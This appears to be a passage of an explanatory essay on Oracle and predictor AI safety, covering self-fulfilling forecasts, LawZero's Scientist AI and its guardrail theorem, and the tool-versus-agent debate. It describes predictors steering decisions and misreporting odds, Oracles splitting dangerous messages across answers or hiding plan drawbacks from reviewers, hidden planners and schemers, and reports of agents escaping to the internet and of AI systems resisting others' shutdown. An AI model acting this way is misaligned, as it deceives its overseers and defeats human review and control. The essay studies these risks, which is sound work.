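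The reward also has to cover a single answer, and the Oracle must have nothing to gain from what happens afterwards. If it tried to maximise its total reward over many weeks, it could send a dangerous message in pieces. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows a list of 32 answers. Two answers in a row can convey any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and ten can convey more than a million billion. The Oracle might also accept a poor score this week if its answer made later questions easier. For the same reason, users who divide a question between two Oracles have to settle the first one's reward before they start the second. Otherwise the two could produce answers that are dangerous only when combined.

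### Learners that shift their own data

So far, the Oracles that steered did so because someone had them choose answers to earn a reward that depended on what happened after the answers were published. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to steer without anyone intending it. The network might learn to run its own search, like the mesa-optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Something other than gradient descent, such as competition between companies, might favour predictors that influence outcomes. A predictor trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it has information that its forecasts have effects. Or future developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradually adjusting weights.

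*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of adding another layer of selection. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's data that the system's own behaviour causes. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers in every round. Both were zero on average, so the best prediction for each was zero. However, if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other number would be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting more than 0.5 therefore made the current prediction slightly worse and the next one much easier.

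Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it responds only to the current error, not to the benefit in the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to predict more than 0.5. Those that happened to do so got easier data and scored better, so the procedure copied them. Learners were still scored on prediction error, and none of them had to model why the higher prediction helped.

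A second test is directly relevant to the low-bandwidth Oracle because the learners' reward covered only the current round. They could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by half a point and raised the next round's by one point, so a learner that maximises only its current reward should defect. A plain policy gradient method learned to defect, but adding population-based training often led to cooperation.

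Another common algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without outer selection, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It then received the point for the earlier cooperation and wrongly credited it to the current one. Limiting an Oracle's reward to a single answer is therefore not enough to ensure that it ignores later ones, and developers would have to check what their training method produces.

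Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which article each user will click. Seeing a topic at the top of the page made users more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built these reactions into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how much real news services change their readers. It shows that a different training method can change users' interests more, even when the measure of success stays the same.

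A remedy called context swapping moves learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. A company that runs several forecasting models and keeps the one whose published forecasts have the best record would be applying a similar selection, probably without thinking of it as training.

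### Forecasts for each possible decision

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by making a separate prediction for each possible decision. In Boeken and colleagues' example, policymakers could ask for the probability of many infections with social distancing and the probability without it. Publishing the forecasts doesn't change the correct answer to either question, as long as they affect infections only through the choice of policy.

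But conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation. Hudson gives an example in which a decision-maker wants the action most likely to succeed. Action A succeeds 50% of the time, and action B succeeds 25% of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it gives the true probabilities for both actions, the decision-maker picks A, and the predictor's expected score is ln(0.5) = −0.69. If it gives the true probability for B but puts A's at only 20%, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected score is −0.56. The predictor therefore scores better by misreporting A's chances, and the false forecast goes undetected because nobody tries A.

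Hudson proposes having two or more predictors compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action then gives no predictor an advantage, because it raises all their scores equally. Hudson proved that the decision-maker ends up with the action they would most prefer if every predictor has access to the true probabilities and there is a suitable method for combining conflicting forecasts.

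Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let the training process calculate how each prediction would affect the decision. Predictors trained separately became better at forecasting the action the decision-maker took, but after an initial improvement they became much worse at forecasting across all the actions. They were steering the decision-maker towards actions that were easier to predict, and its results stopped improving. Predictors trained to compete did not develop this behaviour. Competition also removed it from predictors that had already learned it, and did so faster than training that ignored the effect on the decision, provided that the competing predictions differed slightly.

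This is good evidence that a predictor will learn to steer if its training rewards steering. Like the Sokoban result, it is weaker evidence about an Oracle trained only on existing text than about one rewarded for what happens after it answers.

These effects are harder to measure outside simulations. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines whether the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can help bring those events about. One of its cases is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. The paper leaves the size of the effect open, because researchers can't easily separate the influence of the prices from that of everything else people were hearing.

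Tests on past events avoid that difficulty but can't detect steering. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro forecast markets during the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis, with and without an explanation of how prices and forecasts can feed back into the economy. The explanation's effect on accuracy varied by model. The markets had moved many years earlier, so publishing a forecast could not have made it come true.

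## Can a predictor be trained so that it has no goals of its own?

A predictor that learns only from a fixed record cannot improve its score by changing the world. For example, a network learning to predict last year's rainfall from last year's air pressure cannot alter the rain that fell. A developer who wants a predictor without goals could therefore train it on old data, freeze it, and keep the effects of its answers out of any later training.

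This is a good argument, but it rules out only one source of goals. The people who wrote the data had goals, which the network may learn to imitate. Training may also produce a network that runs its own search, for reasons unrelated to influencing the world.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed two such designs. One was an Oracle without a self-concept. It would model the world in detail but not know that it was a machine producing outputs, so it could not plan to use them. Keeping it ignorant would be difficult, since an Oracle that reads the news might find a description of itself. If it stayed ignorant, it would be wrong about anything its answers affected.

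Byrnes's other design relied on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of its data, as language models do when predicting the next word. The right answer exists before the network guesses, so a manipulative guess would just be wrong. But much of the text that language models learn from comes from people trying to persuade, impress or deceive someone, and a network that completes such text well can imitate those people.

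### What Scientist AI would learn

LawZero, a non-profit that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to solve this second problem. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would explain what people write rather than imitate it. They hoped it would help scientists, block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and support research on building smarter systems safely. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two while increasing the third.

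The 2025 proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed it into a mathematical argument about the system's central component, the Predictor, written Q. Given a context x and a statement y, Q returns a probability Q(y | x). For example, Q might assign 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*).

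Training aims at the answer an ideal reasoner would give after seeing the dataset Dₙ, which contains n observations:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The prior, P₀, gives the reasoner's probabilities before it sees any data. Like Solomonoff's prior, it should be broad and favour short descriptions, in this case descriptions of how some facts cause others. The training error J(Q) is zero only if Q agrees with Pₙ on every question. The prior and the data determine one correct answer to each question, so a Predictor that matches Pₙ cannot choose answers for their effects.

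Before training, a program would mark every record in the data as either a fact or a communication act. Facts include direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs. Almost everything else is a communication act, recorded as a statement that a certain person or organisation said something at a certain time. For example, "The Earth is flat" would be recorded as a claim by the Flat Earth Society, and Q would have to estimate whether it is true.

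Suppose, for example, that one new drug in five works, and that drug makers announce success for 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. A system that imitates drug makers would announce success for 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 67% of drugs. A system that infers the best explanation for an announcement of success would put the chance that the drug works at 0.19 / 0.67, or about 28%.

To apply Q to that question, a second component called the Explainer generates possible explanations for each record, and Q estimates how likely they are. When someone claims X, the explanations must include "X is true". The Explainer doesn't have to be neutral, because Q evaluates every explanation it generates.

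It is less clear that Q would learn what "X is true" means in subjects with few verified facts. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the verified facts, mostly from mathematics and programming, mainly teach the system how to express a fact. Wiblin could imagine this carrying over to psychology, but could also imagine it failing. Bengio expected that if it failed, Q would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, reflecting its uncertainty.

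That would be a safe way to fail. A worse way would be for Q to learn that in psychology "X is true" means "a respected textbook would say X". This reading would fit most of the data, and Q could then confidently repeat the textbooks' mistakes. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong reading would eventually clash with other evidence, though they present this as an assumption for experiments to test. They propose checking whether Q's answers stay consistent across translations, paraphrases and contradictions.

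### Training without consequences

LawZero calls its main training rule consequence invariance. Under this rule, the error measure, the weight updates and the choice of which checkpoint to keep must not reward or penalise a Predictor for what happens, or would happen, after people read its answers. LawZero compares a forecaster rewarded for correct predictions to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The footballer would gain nothing by throwing a game if he were scored only on matches that had already been played.

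Q may still learn to predict the effects of its answers. Developers may also add later events to a new dataset and train a new Predictor on it. One version's forecasts could then influence the next version's data, as with the company whose forecast drifted towards a fixed point. Retraining in this way would not select forecasts for that influence. But LawZero would break its own rule if it kept whichever version had the best record on published forecasts.

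Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the Predictor with its answers reshuffled to match. Training must treat the two alike:

J(σQ) = J(Q),

and a training step must be as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′.

Their example is a marker that moves left or right along a number line. Q publishes the probability that it will move right, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes that the true probability. One possible reshuffling swaps left and right. A Predictor unaffected by this swap must give forecasts at 5 and −5 that add up to 100%. If Q steered the marker towards 10, it would forecast 75% at both places, which adds up to 150%, so it would fail the test. However, a Predictor that steers towards 0 would forecast 25% at 5 and 75% at −5,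 and would pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Another limitation is that the rule applies to training, not to the finished Predictor. If the initial networks also show no preference for left or right, training that obeys the rule is as likely to produce a Predictor that steers towards 10 as one that steers towards −10, but it could still produce one or the other fairly often. LawZero needs a separate argument to show that such Predictors are rare.

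### The scaffold and the guardrail

Q only returns probabilities. Ordinary code, which LawZero calls the scaffold, selects the queries sent to Q and the output shown to the user. Any choice among answers has to follow written criteria that people can inspect. For example, if several forecasts would each come true once published, the scaffold could select the one with the least predicted harm. To do this, it must query Q about what would happen if each forecast were published. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting accurate answers to such queries an open problem.

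The scaffold also runs a guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it asks Q for the probability of a specified harm H if the user sees the answer (p₁) and if the user gets no answer (p₀). The added risk is the difference in log odds, or zero if that difference is negative:

added risk = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

If the added risk reaches a threshold, the user sees only "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the added risk in log-odds would be −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75. Any lower threshold would block the answer.

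Small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of 100 answers raised the log odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects added up, the odds would be about 148 times as high. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm would become about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore assume separately that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if Q matched Pₙ exactly.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can write a formula for harm in matters that involve people and society. In LawZero's design, people describe harm in ordinary language, and Q accounts for the different things the description might mean.

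### The theorem

With more computing power, Q should get closer to Pₙ, so if Pₙ is safe with its guardrail, Q should eventually be safe too. But training might pass through dangerous Predictors, or stop at one. The guardrail uses the same Q that it is supposed to check, so a Predictor that underestimated the harm from its own dangerous answers could let them through.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if running it behind its guardrail would raise the log odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They measure this increase using Pₙ, so a hazard that nobody could infer from the data doesn't count.

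They then sort Predictors into loss bands, so that all Predictors in a band have nearly the same training error. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For networks with random initial weights, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. Training multiplies that share within any band by at most C_bad.

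Here is an example with invented numbers and only two bands:

| Band | Dangerous at random start | Dangerous after training | Share of trained Predictors in band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High error | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 20% |
| Low error | 4 in a million | 40 in a million | 80% |

R_shell is 4 in a million, from the low-error band. Training multiplies the dangerous share by 10 in that band and by 3 in the other, so C_bad is 10. The theorem then limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor to 40 in a million. The actual probability is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 40 = 32.6 in a million. If C_bad were 250,000 instead, the limit would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

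The proof needs only a few lines. The dangerous share in each band is at most R_shell at the start, so after training it is at most C_bad × R_shell. An average over the bands can't be higher than that. All the difficulty lies in showing that the two numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Pₙ is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if training multiplies danger by no more than C_bad | Proved |
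| R_shell is small for real networks | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| The guardrail is adequate if Q equals Pₙ | Assumed |
| Q learns what factual statements mean | Assumed, with supporting arguments |

In the April interview, Bengio described the remaining risk as astronomically small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, more carefully calls the result a formal case that depends on assumptions. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that someone builds from the Predictor.

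### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

Bengio and colleagues consider a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If each mistake has a 1% chance and the mistakes are independent, the probability of making all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

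Their appendix makes the same point geometrically, representing a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter for a particular harm, which requires at least 10% of the total squared error to fall on them. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is 1%, and the appendix's formula puts the chance of reaching 10% below 1 in 10³¹.

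But a network's decisions about what is harmless are related. If it had learned from too few examples that affectionate replies never hurt anyone, this one mistake could lead it to approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the networks in a band had learned this, about 1% would be dangerous, even though none of them had a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks commonly vary. They include a correction for the difference between real initial networks and an even spread of errors, but nobody knows how large it is.

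Even if dangerous Predictors were extremely rare among random networks, training might still produce them. Networks that write fluent French are also extremely rare, yet developers routinely train them. The theorem partly allows for this because it compares Predictors with similar training error, and a network that writes French has a much lower error on French text than a random one. The risk depends on whether training favours dangerous Predictors over equally accurate safe ones.

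Others have used counting to argue that training is dangerous because it will probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. They argue that very many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while comparatively few would make it behave well for the right reasons. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new ones than succeed on both. Trained networks still often succeed on both, so counting functions is a poor way to predict what training will find.

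Their objection also weakens counting arguments for safety. Bengio and colleagues have a partial defence, because R_shell weights Predictors by how often random initial weights produce them, and C_bad allows for the effect of training. They expect C_bad to be small mainly because nothing in the training signal favours dangerous Predictors. But ordinary training doesn't directly reward success on unseen examples either, and networks still generalise because their architecture and training favour some functions over others. Nobody has shown that these biases are neutral between safe and dangerous Predictors.

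Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Researchers could also check whether dangerous Predictors differ in anything that affects training, such as the size of the gradients. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar error would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

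### An optimiser inside the Predictor

Training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that runs its own search with its own objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that their argument covers this case, because it concerns the errors a Predictor makes and not their cause. Whether the errors come from a hidden goal or from bad luck, the Predictor can do serious harm only by making a rare, coordinated pattern of them. They add that each such error increases J, and that Q keeps no memory from one question to the next. A hidden planner would also have to reveal itself in the explanations or give answers that don't follow from them.

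Ten thousand matching errors would be an incredible coincidence if a network's errors were independent, but a network with a hidden goal and a good model of the world could easily coordinate them by working out each one when it was needed. So we need to know how often random initial weights and training produce such a network, which we can't find by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors.

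The penalty in J may also be tiny. If safety questions make up 1% of training and a Predictor lies on one in a million of them, it lies on one training question in 100 million. Unless those errors are enormous, its average error will be almost the same as that of an honest Predictor.

Some harms might take only one error. If Q wrongly approves a program that builds an unsafe agent, the agent can cause harm without any further errors from Q. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. The counting argument gives less protection against a single large error, which isn't especially unlikely in the way that 10,000 coordinated errors are.

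The explanations are a useful safeguard, but Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in them. In Anthropic's rhyming experiment, for instance, researchers had to look inside the model to find a word it had prepared before writing the line.

There is still a fairly good reason to expect fewer hidden goals in a system like this, because training for accuracy on old data rewards a planner only for improving the predictions, not for achieving anything in the world. Consequence-invariant training therefore removes one important pressure towards agency, but the theorem does not show that the remaining pressures are too weak to produce hidden goals.

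### Is imitation already safe?

LawZero wants to avoid imitation because people have drives that nobody would want in a powerful AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, for example, that AI systems have disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He found it hard to see how this would help them earn rewards, and thought they had probably picked it up from human text.

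Michael Cohen, who also co-wrote both Scientist AI papers, is more optimistic about imitation. He and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction, because an accurate imitator does roughly what the person it imitates would do in the same situation, and hardly anyone would try to wipe out humanity. Their claim is only about extinction, and an imitator of a liar would still lie.

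Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper on scenarios in which part of the imitator takes control of the whole. They find the "rational subroutine" argument implausible, with good reason. In this argument, the imitator needs a procedure that plans, because people plan, and this procedure then pursues its own ends. To predict a chess player's moves, a procedure has to plan for what the player wants. If it planned for something else, its predictions would usually get worse, and training would weaken it.

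The deceptive alignment argument tries to get round this by positing a scheming planner that predicts people perfectly only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter also reject this argument. Such a planner would have to work out that it was in training, decide to cooperate, and then predict the person anyway. A network that simply predicts the person makes the same predictions in fewer steps, so selecting for accuracy alone doesn't favour the planner. Training could still reach a planner first, but anyone who expects that needs to explain why.

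The argument also requires the model to remain an imitator, but most current language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned from human text. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that even an imitator with ordinary human flaws could become dangerous if it ran as many copies that communicated much faster than people can.

### Would anyone use it, and does it exist?

Critics have asked whether a system that never acts could do science well. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, argues that nobody can work out causes from observations without either acting or making assumptions about causes. For example, ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because of hot weather, but more records of both won't reveal this unless the data contain other clues. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that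 causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another.

Bengio answers that Q can learn from other people's experiments and from records of what happened when any agent acted. Q can also estimate how informative a new experiment would be, and a separate system or a person can run it. This largely meets the objection in principle, because the data would include the results of actions. Scientist AI may still be at a disadvantage, since a rival that can run its own experiments as it learns won't have to wait for somebody else's data.

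The same post warns that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such a plan by estimating the harm from releasing it. This check makes Scientist AI safer than an Oracle that displays every plan it finds, but only if Q detects the danger.

Wiblin objected, much as Tallinn had in 2011, that anyone could easily turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio agrees and plans to build such an agent himself. He accepts that an agent trained separately from the guardrail might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. For example, if the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that searched through a million harmful plans would find about 100 that passed. He would therefore train the agent and the guardrail as one network, and keep the agent away from plans where the guardrail is unsure.

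This might help with mistakes the guardrail is uncertain about, but not with confident ones. Bengio says similar mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the 2026 paper leaves that for later work.

LawZero had not reported a finished Scientist AI by November 2026. The 2026 paper lists what the program that sorts facts from claims must do, but doesn't supply the program. In the interview, Bengio described plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and to fine-tune larger existing ones. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but it loses the mathematical guarantee because the starting network has already learned to imitate people. Bengio thought fine-tuning would probably work well enough to be worth trying, and hoped to show that models become more honest with more of this training while staying equally capable. That comparison is difficult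 because, as LawZero had already found, the benchmark scores of most open models drop after almost any fine-tuning. Bengio took this as a sign that their developers had trained them to do well on those tests.

Training a full-sized model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, but LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April. Wiblin reports that critics fear Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 Canadian magazine article. These products will first be used to monitor agents that other companies have built.

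## Does an Oracle need the same design analysis as an agent?

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky thought that building an Oracle would take almost the same skills as designing a safe agent. He expected Oracles and agents to differ much less on the inside than on the outside.

If a hospital wanted shorter waits in its emergency department, an agent would change the staff rota and the booking system itself, while an Oracle with fixed code and weights would print a plan for the managers. A safety analysis of the agent has to solve at least seven problems, and most of them also arise in some form for the Oracle.

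### The seven problems

The hospital first has to state its objective. If it scores plans by the average wait, the best plan may be to turn patients away at the door. Managers would probably notice this in a printed plan, but the hospital needs to fix the score whether it uses an Oracle or an agent.

Stating an objective has turned out to be easier in some ways than people expected. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum post by Ben West, recalled a standard example in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron. A broom that maximises the probability of a full cauldron would never stop, because one more bucket might raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%. The commenter pointed out that ChatGPT doesn't take requests this literally, and expected that a robot running a similar model would fill the cauldron and stop. Such a model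 learned its common sense from human text, so nobody had to write it down. But because the criterion it uses can't be read, part of the work moves from writing an objective to finding out what the model has learned.

The system also has to know what the objective refers to. Suppose the hospital's records measure a wait from registration to the first meeting with a doctor. A plan that made patients queue outside before registering would improve the records without helping anybody. Yudkowsky's version of this problem was how to find the user inside a model of the world that the AI had built. He also noted that AIXI assumes a sharp boundary between itself and its environment, and so might drop an anvil on its own head. An Oracle can't physically do this, but it could make a similar mistake in a plan, for instance by recommending that the hospital switch off the Oracle's own server to save money.

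Understandable answers matter more for an Oracle than for an agent, because the Oracle's main safeguard is that managers read the plan. The agent could make 3,000 changes to the rota without anyone understanding them. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”?*, a 2012 forum post, suggests that a tool would choose its answer and how to present it separately, much as Karnofsky's fixed printer would. That would rule out the report that frightens a patient into suicide, but the tool would still need a criterion for a good presentation.

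Freezing the network's weights preserves any goals it learned in training, so developers have to test the Oracle for them just as they would test the agent. The risk to the hospital is probably lower if the Oracle learned only from old records, since that training never rewarded it for what happened in any hospital.

The Oracle's builders must also allow for the effects of its answers. If the managers announce its prediction that waits will soon fall, more people may come and the waits may grow. An agent's designers must consider many more ways it can affect the world, but an Oracle's answers alone can cause problems, which is why people have proposed counterfactual Oracles and training without consequences.

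An Oracle with fixed code mostly avoids the problem of keeping goals stable under self-modification. The hospital's Oracle never has to check whether a rewritten version of itself would still aim to shorten waits. The problem returns if the Oracle helps to write its successor, or if a program it wrote can modify its weights.

The last problem is that an agent may have reasons to stay running or gain resources, because both help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a system built for a bounded task need not have such reasons, however intelligent it is. He relied on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can, more or less, be combined with any goal, including a very limited one. An Oracle that has to produce a hospital plan within an hour, and is scored only on that plan, gains nothing from staying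 on until tomorrow. It might still gain from more computing power during the hour, so a deadline doesn't remove every incentive.

Real systems have already gone after resources they weren't supposed to have. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in 2026, got onto the internet against instructions, and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. These agents could run programs, so the incident is weak evidence about a system that can only print text, but it does show that telling a system to stay within limits is not enough.

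| Problem | Does it remain for an Oracle with fixed code? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the objective | Yes, if it ranks plans | A bad score picks a bad plan, though people can reject it |
| Knowing what the world model refers to | Yes, for questions about the world | A plan can improve the records without helping patients |
| Making answers understandable | Yes, and it matters more | Human review is the main safeguard |
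| Checking for learned goals | Yes | Training produces them and fixed weights preserve them |
| Allowing for the effects of answers | Yes, but through fewer channels | People act on answers, though suitable training can avoid rewarding the Oracle for this |
| Keeping goals stable under self-modification | Mostly no | It returns if the Oracle helps to build its successor |
| Incentives to stay running or gain resources | Depends on the task | A score for one answer gives little reason, and a score over many answers gives more |

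An Oracle with a narrower job can avoid nearly all of these problems. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* described one that receives only some axioms and a mathematical statement, has to prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible, and is then restored to its initial state by its operators. The objective is exact and the answer is easy to check. The system has no information about people or computers in the outside world, including where to find the extra hardware that would raise its score. Another commenter replied that such a system becomes much more useful with some knowledge of physics, and potentially very dangerous with enough knowledge of the Earth and humans. The hospital's planner needs that knowledge to do its job.

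For the hospital's planner, Yudkowsky was about right that fixed code removes only one part of the work. The table doesn't show how large that part is, and self-modification might be harder to analyse than several of the other parts together. He also thought specialists should decide whether to build an Oracle at all, and that they would have to compare the risks with and without self-modification and know what human approval adds.

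Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined Oracles because making unrestricted AI safe had proved considerably harder than expected. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an Oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. This is consistent with the table, but it doesn't specify how much safer an Oracle would be, which depends on the questions it answers and how its developers train it.

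### When people follow the advice

Some critics think the comparison is too generous to Oracles. If the managers do whatever the Oracle recommends, the hospital changes just as it would under an agent. On this view, an Oracle is either useless, because people ignore it, or as dangerous as an agent.

Defenders of Oracles reply that the important difference is how each system selects its outputs. An agent selects outputs to bring about a result, so if people try to prevent that result, the agent looks for outputs that will achieve it anyway. An Oracle that selects answers by a criterion such as truth gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it.

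This reply works well for simple factual questions but is less complete for plans, because the user can ask the Oracle to select a plan by its consequences. If an engineer asks which code would make a robot tidy a room fastest, and loads the answer into the robot without reading it, the robot's behaviour can be strongly optimised for a badly chosen objective even though the answer is truthful.

Drexler makes the defence more precise for advice. Let V be the expected benefit of a plan if people carry it out, and q the probability that they accept it. If rejected plans have no effect, a system that optimises for results maximises q × V, whereas Drexler would have the system maximise V alone.

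Suppose the hospital's Oracle can recommend closing a clinic or buying a new booking system:

| Advice | Minutes saved if followed (V) | Chance of acceptance (q) | Expected saving (q × V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the clinic, described honestly | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Close the clinic, with the drawbacks hidden | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Buy the booking system, described honestly | 30 | 90% | 27 |

A system that maximises expected savings hides the drawbacks. Under Drexler's rule, both descriptions of the closure score 50, so the Oracle's score favours neither deceiving the managers nor being honest with them, and something else has to make the description accurate. Developers must also train for V carefully. If they score the Oracle only on advice that people accepted, it may learn to misdescribe plans whose results are hard to predict, as Hudson's forecaster did when it misreported the chances of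 action A.

Human review is more valuable if the Oracle must choose plans without considering whether reviewers will accept them. Suppose the ten best-scoring plans are all harmful in ways the score doesn't measure, and reviewers would catch nine of them. If the Oracle ignores the reviewers, they will catch the harm about nine times in ten. But if it also considers the chance that they will accept a plan, it will pick the one they would miss.

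In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong described a similar effect over time. A plan to kill people one after another would fail if humans had to carry it out, because they would stop after the first deaths. A tool that scored plans by what would actually happen would therefore favour plans that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. Armstrong also thought its plans would tend to bring people back for more advice, because advice from a superintelligent system is very useful.

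He developed this thought in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), arguing that for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The hospital's best option might well be to put the Oracle in charge of the rota. Drexler's rule doesn't prevent the Oracle from recommending this, because the option could have the highest V without any deception. The managers can reject the recommendation if they recognise it, but they might miss it if the change were a side effect of a complicated plan.

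One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that never stops, since that would disobey the instruction. Another correctly replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan and the plan can still create an agent. But the first commenter had a point that a well-stated request can help. For example, a hospital could ask only for plans that leave people in charge.

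An Oracle that ignores how its answers affect its users has no incentive to manipulate them, but it also won't warn them of dangers unless asked. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asked whether an Oracle would think about the consequences of answering, and whether it would care about them as its users do and warn them of dangers. If it didn't, users would have to ask separately what would happen if they followed a proposed plan, or have a program ask, as LawZero's guardrail does.

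### Services instead of a single mind

Drexler thought that much of the debate wrongly pictured advanced AI as a single mind. He expected companies to develop many AI services, including services that develop new services. Together these could do anything a general agent could, although no single service would have a general goal.

Drexler described how an engineering design service might work. One component discusses the request with the user, and another turns it into technical specifications. The core repeatedly generates designs, simulates them and scores them. No component is tasked with improving itself or maximising a score over the whole state of the world. The system searches very hard, but only through designs. He argued that broad knowledge doesn't change this, because a translation system may need extensive knowledge of the world, yet its task is finished once it has produced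 a text.

Drexler also expected strong optimisation to keep the components focused, since any activity outside the task would waste computing power. This is a good argument that a translator would not spend half its time looking for more computers. It is a weaker argument against a learned goal that leads to the same behaviour in training, like the preference for red things, because that goal wastes no computing power until conditions change. Drexler acknowledged that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study, and that AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

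Drexler's account of how AI would improve itself has held up well so far. He argued in 2019 that progress would come from automating research tasks, and that an agent rewriting itself had no natural role in this. AlphaEvolve and the coding agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up the development of later models in roughly this way, though many of these systems are agents, which he had considered optional.

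### Why tools might lose to agents

Even if a safe Oracle is possible, people might not use it. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more intelligent than tools and worth more money.

The economic argument is mainly that human review causes delay, which takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a plan and a person takes one hour to review it. Removing the reviewer cuts the total from ten hours to nine. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it prepares the plan in 5.4 minutes, and removing the reviewer cuts the total from 65.4 minutes to 5.4, making the process about 12 times faster.

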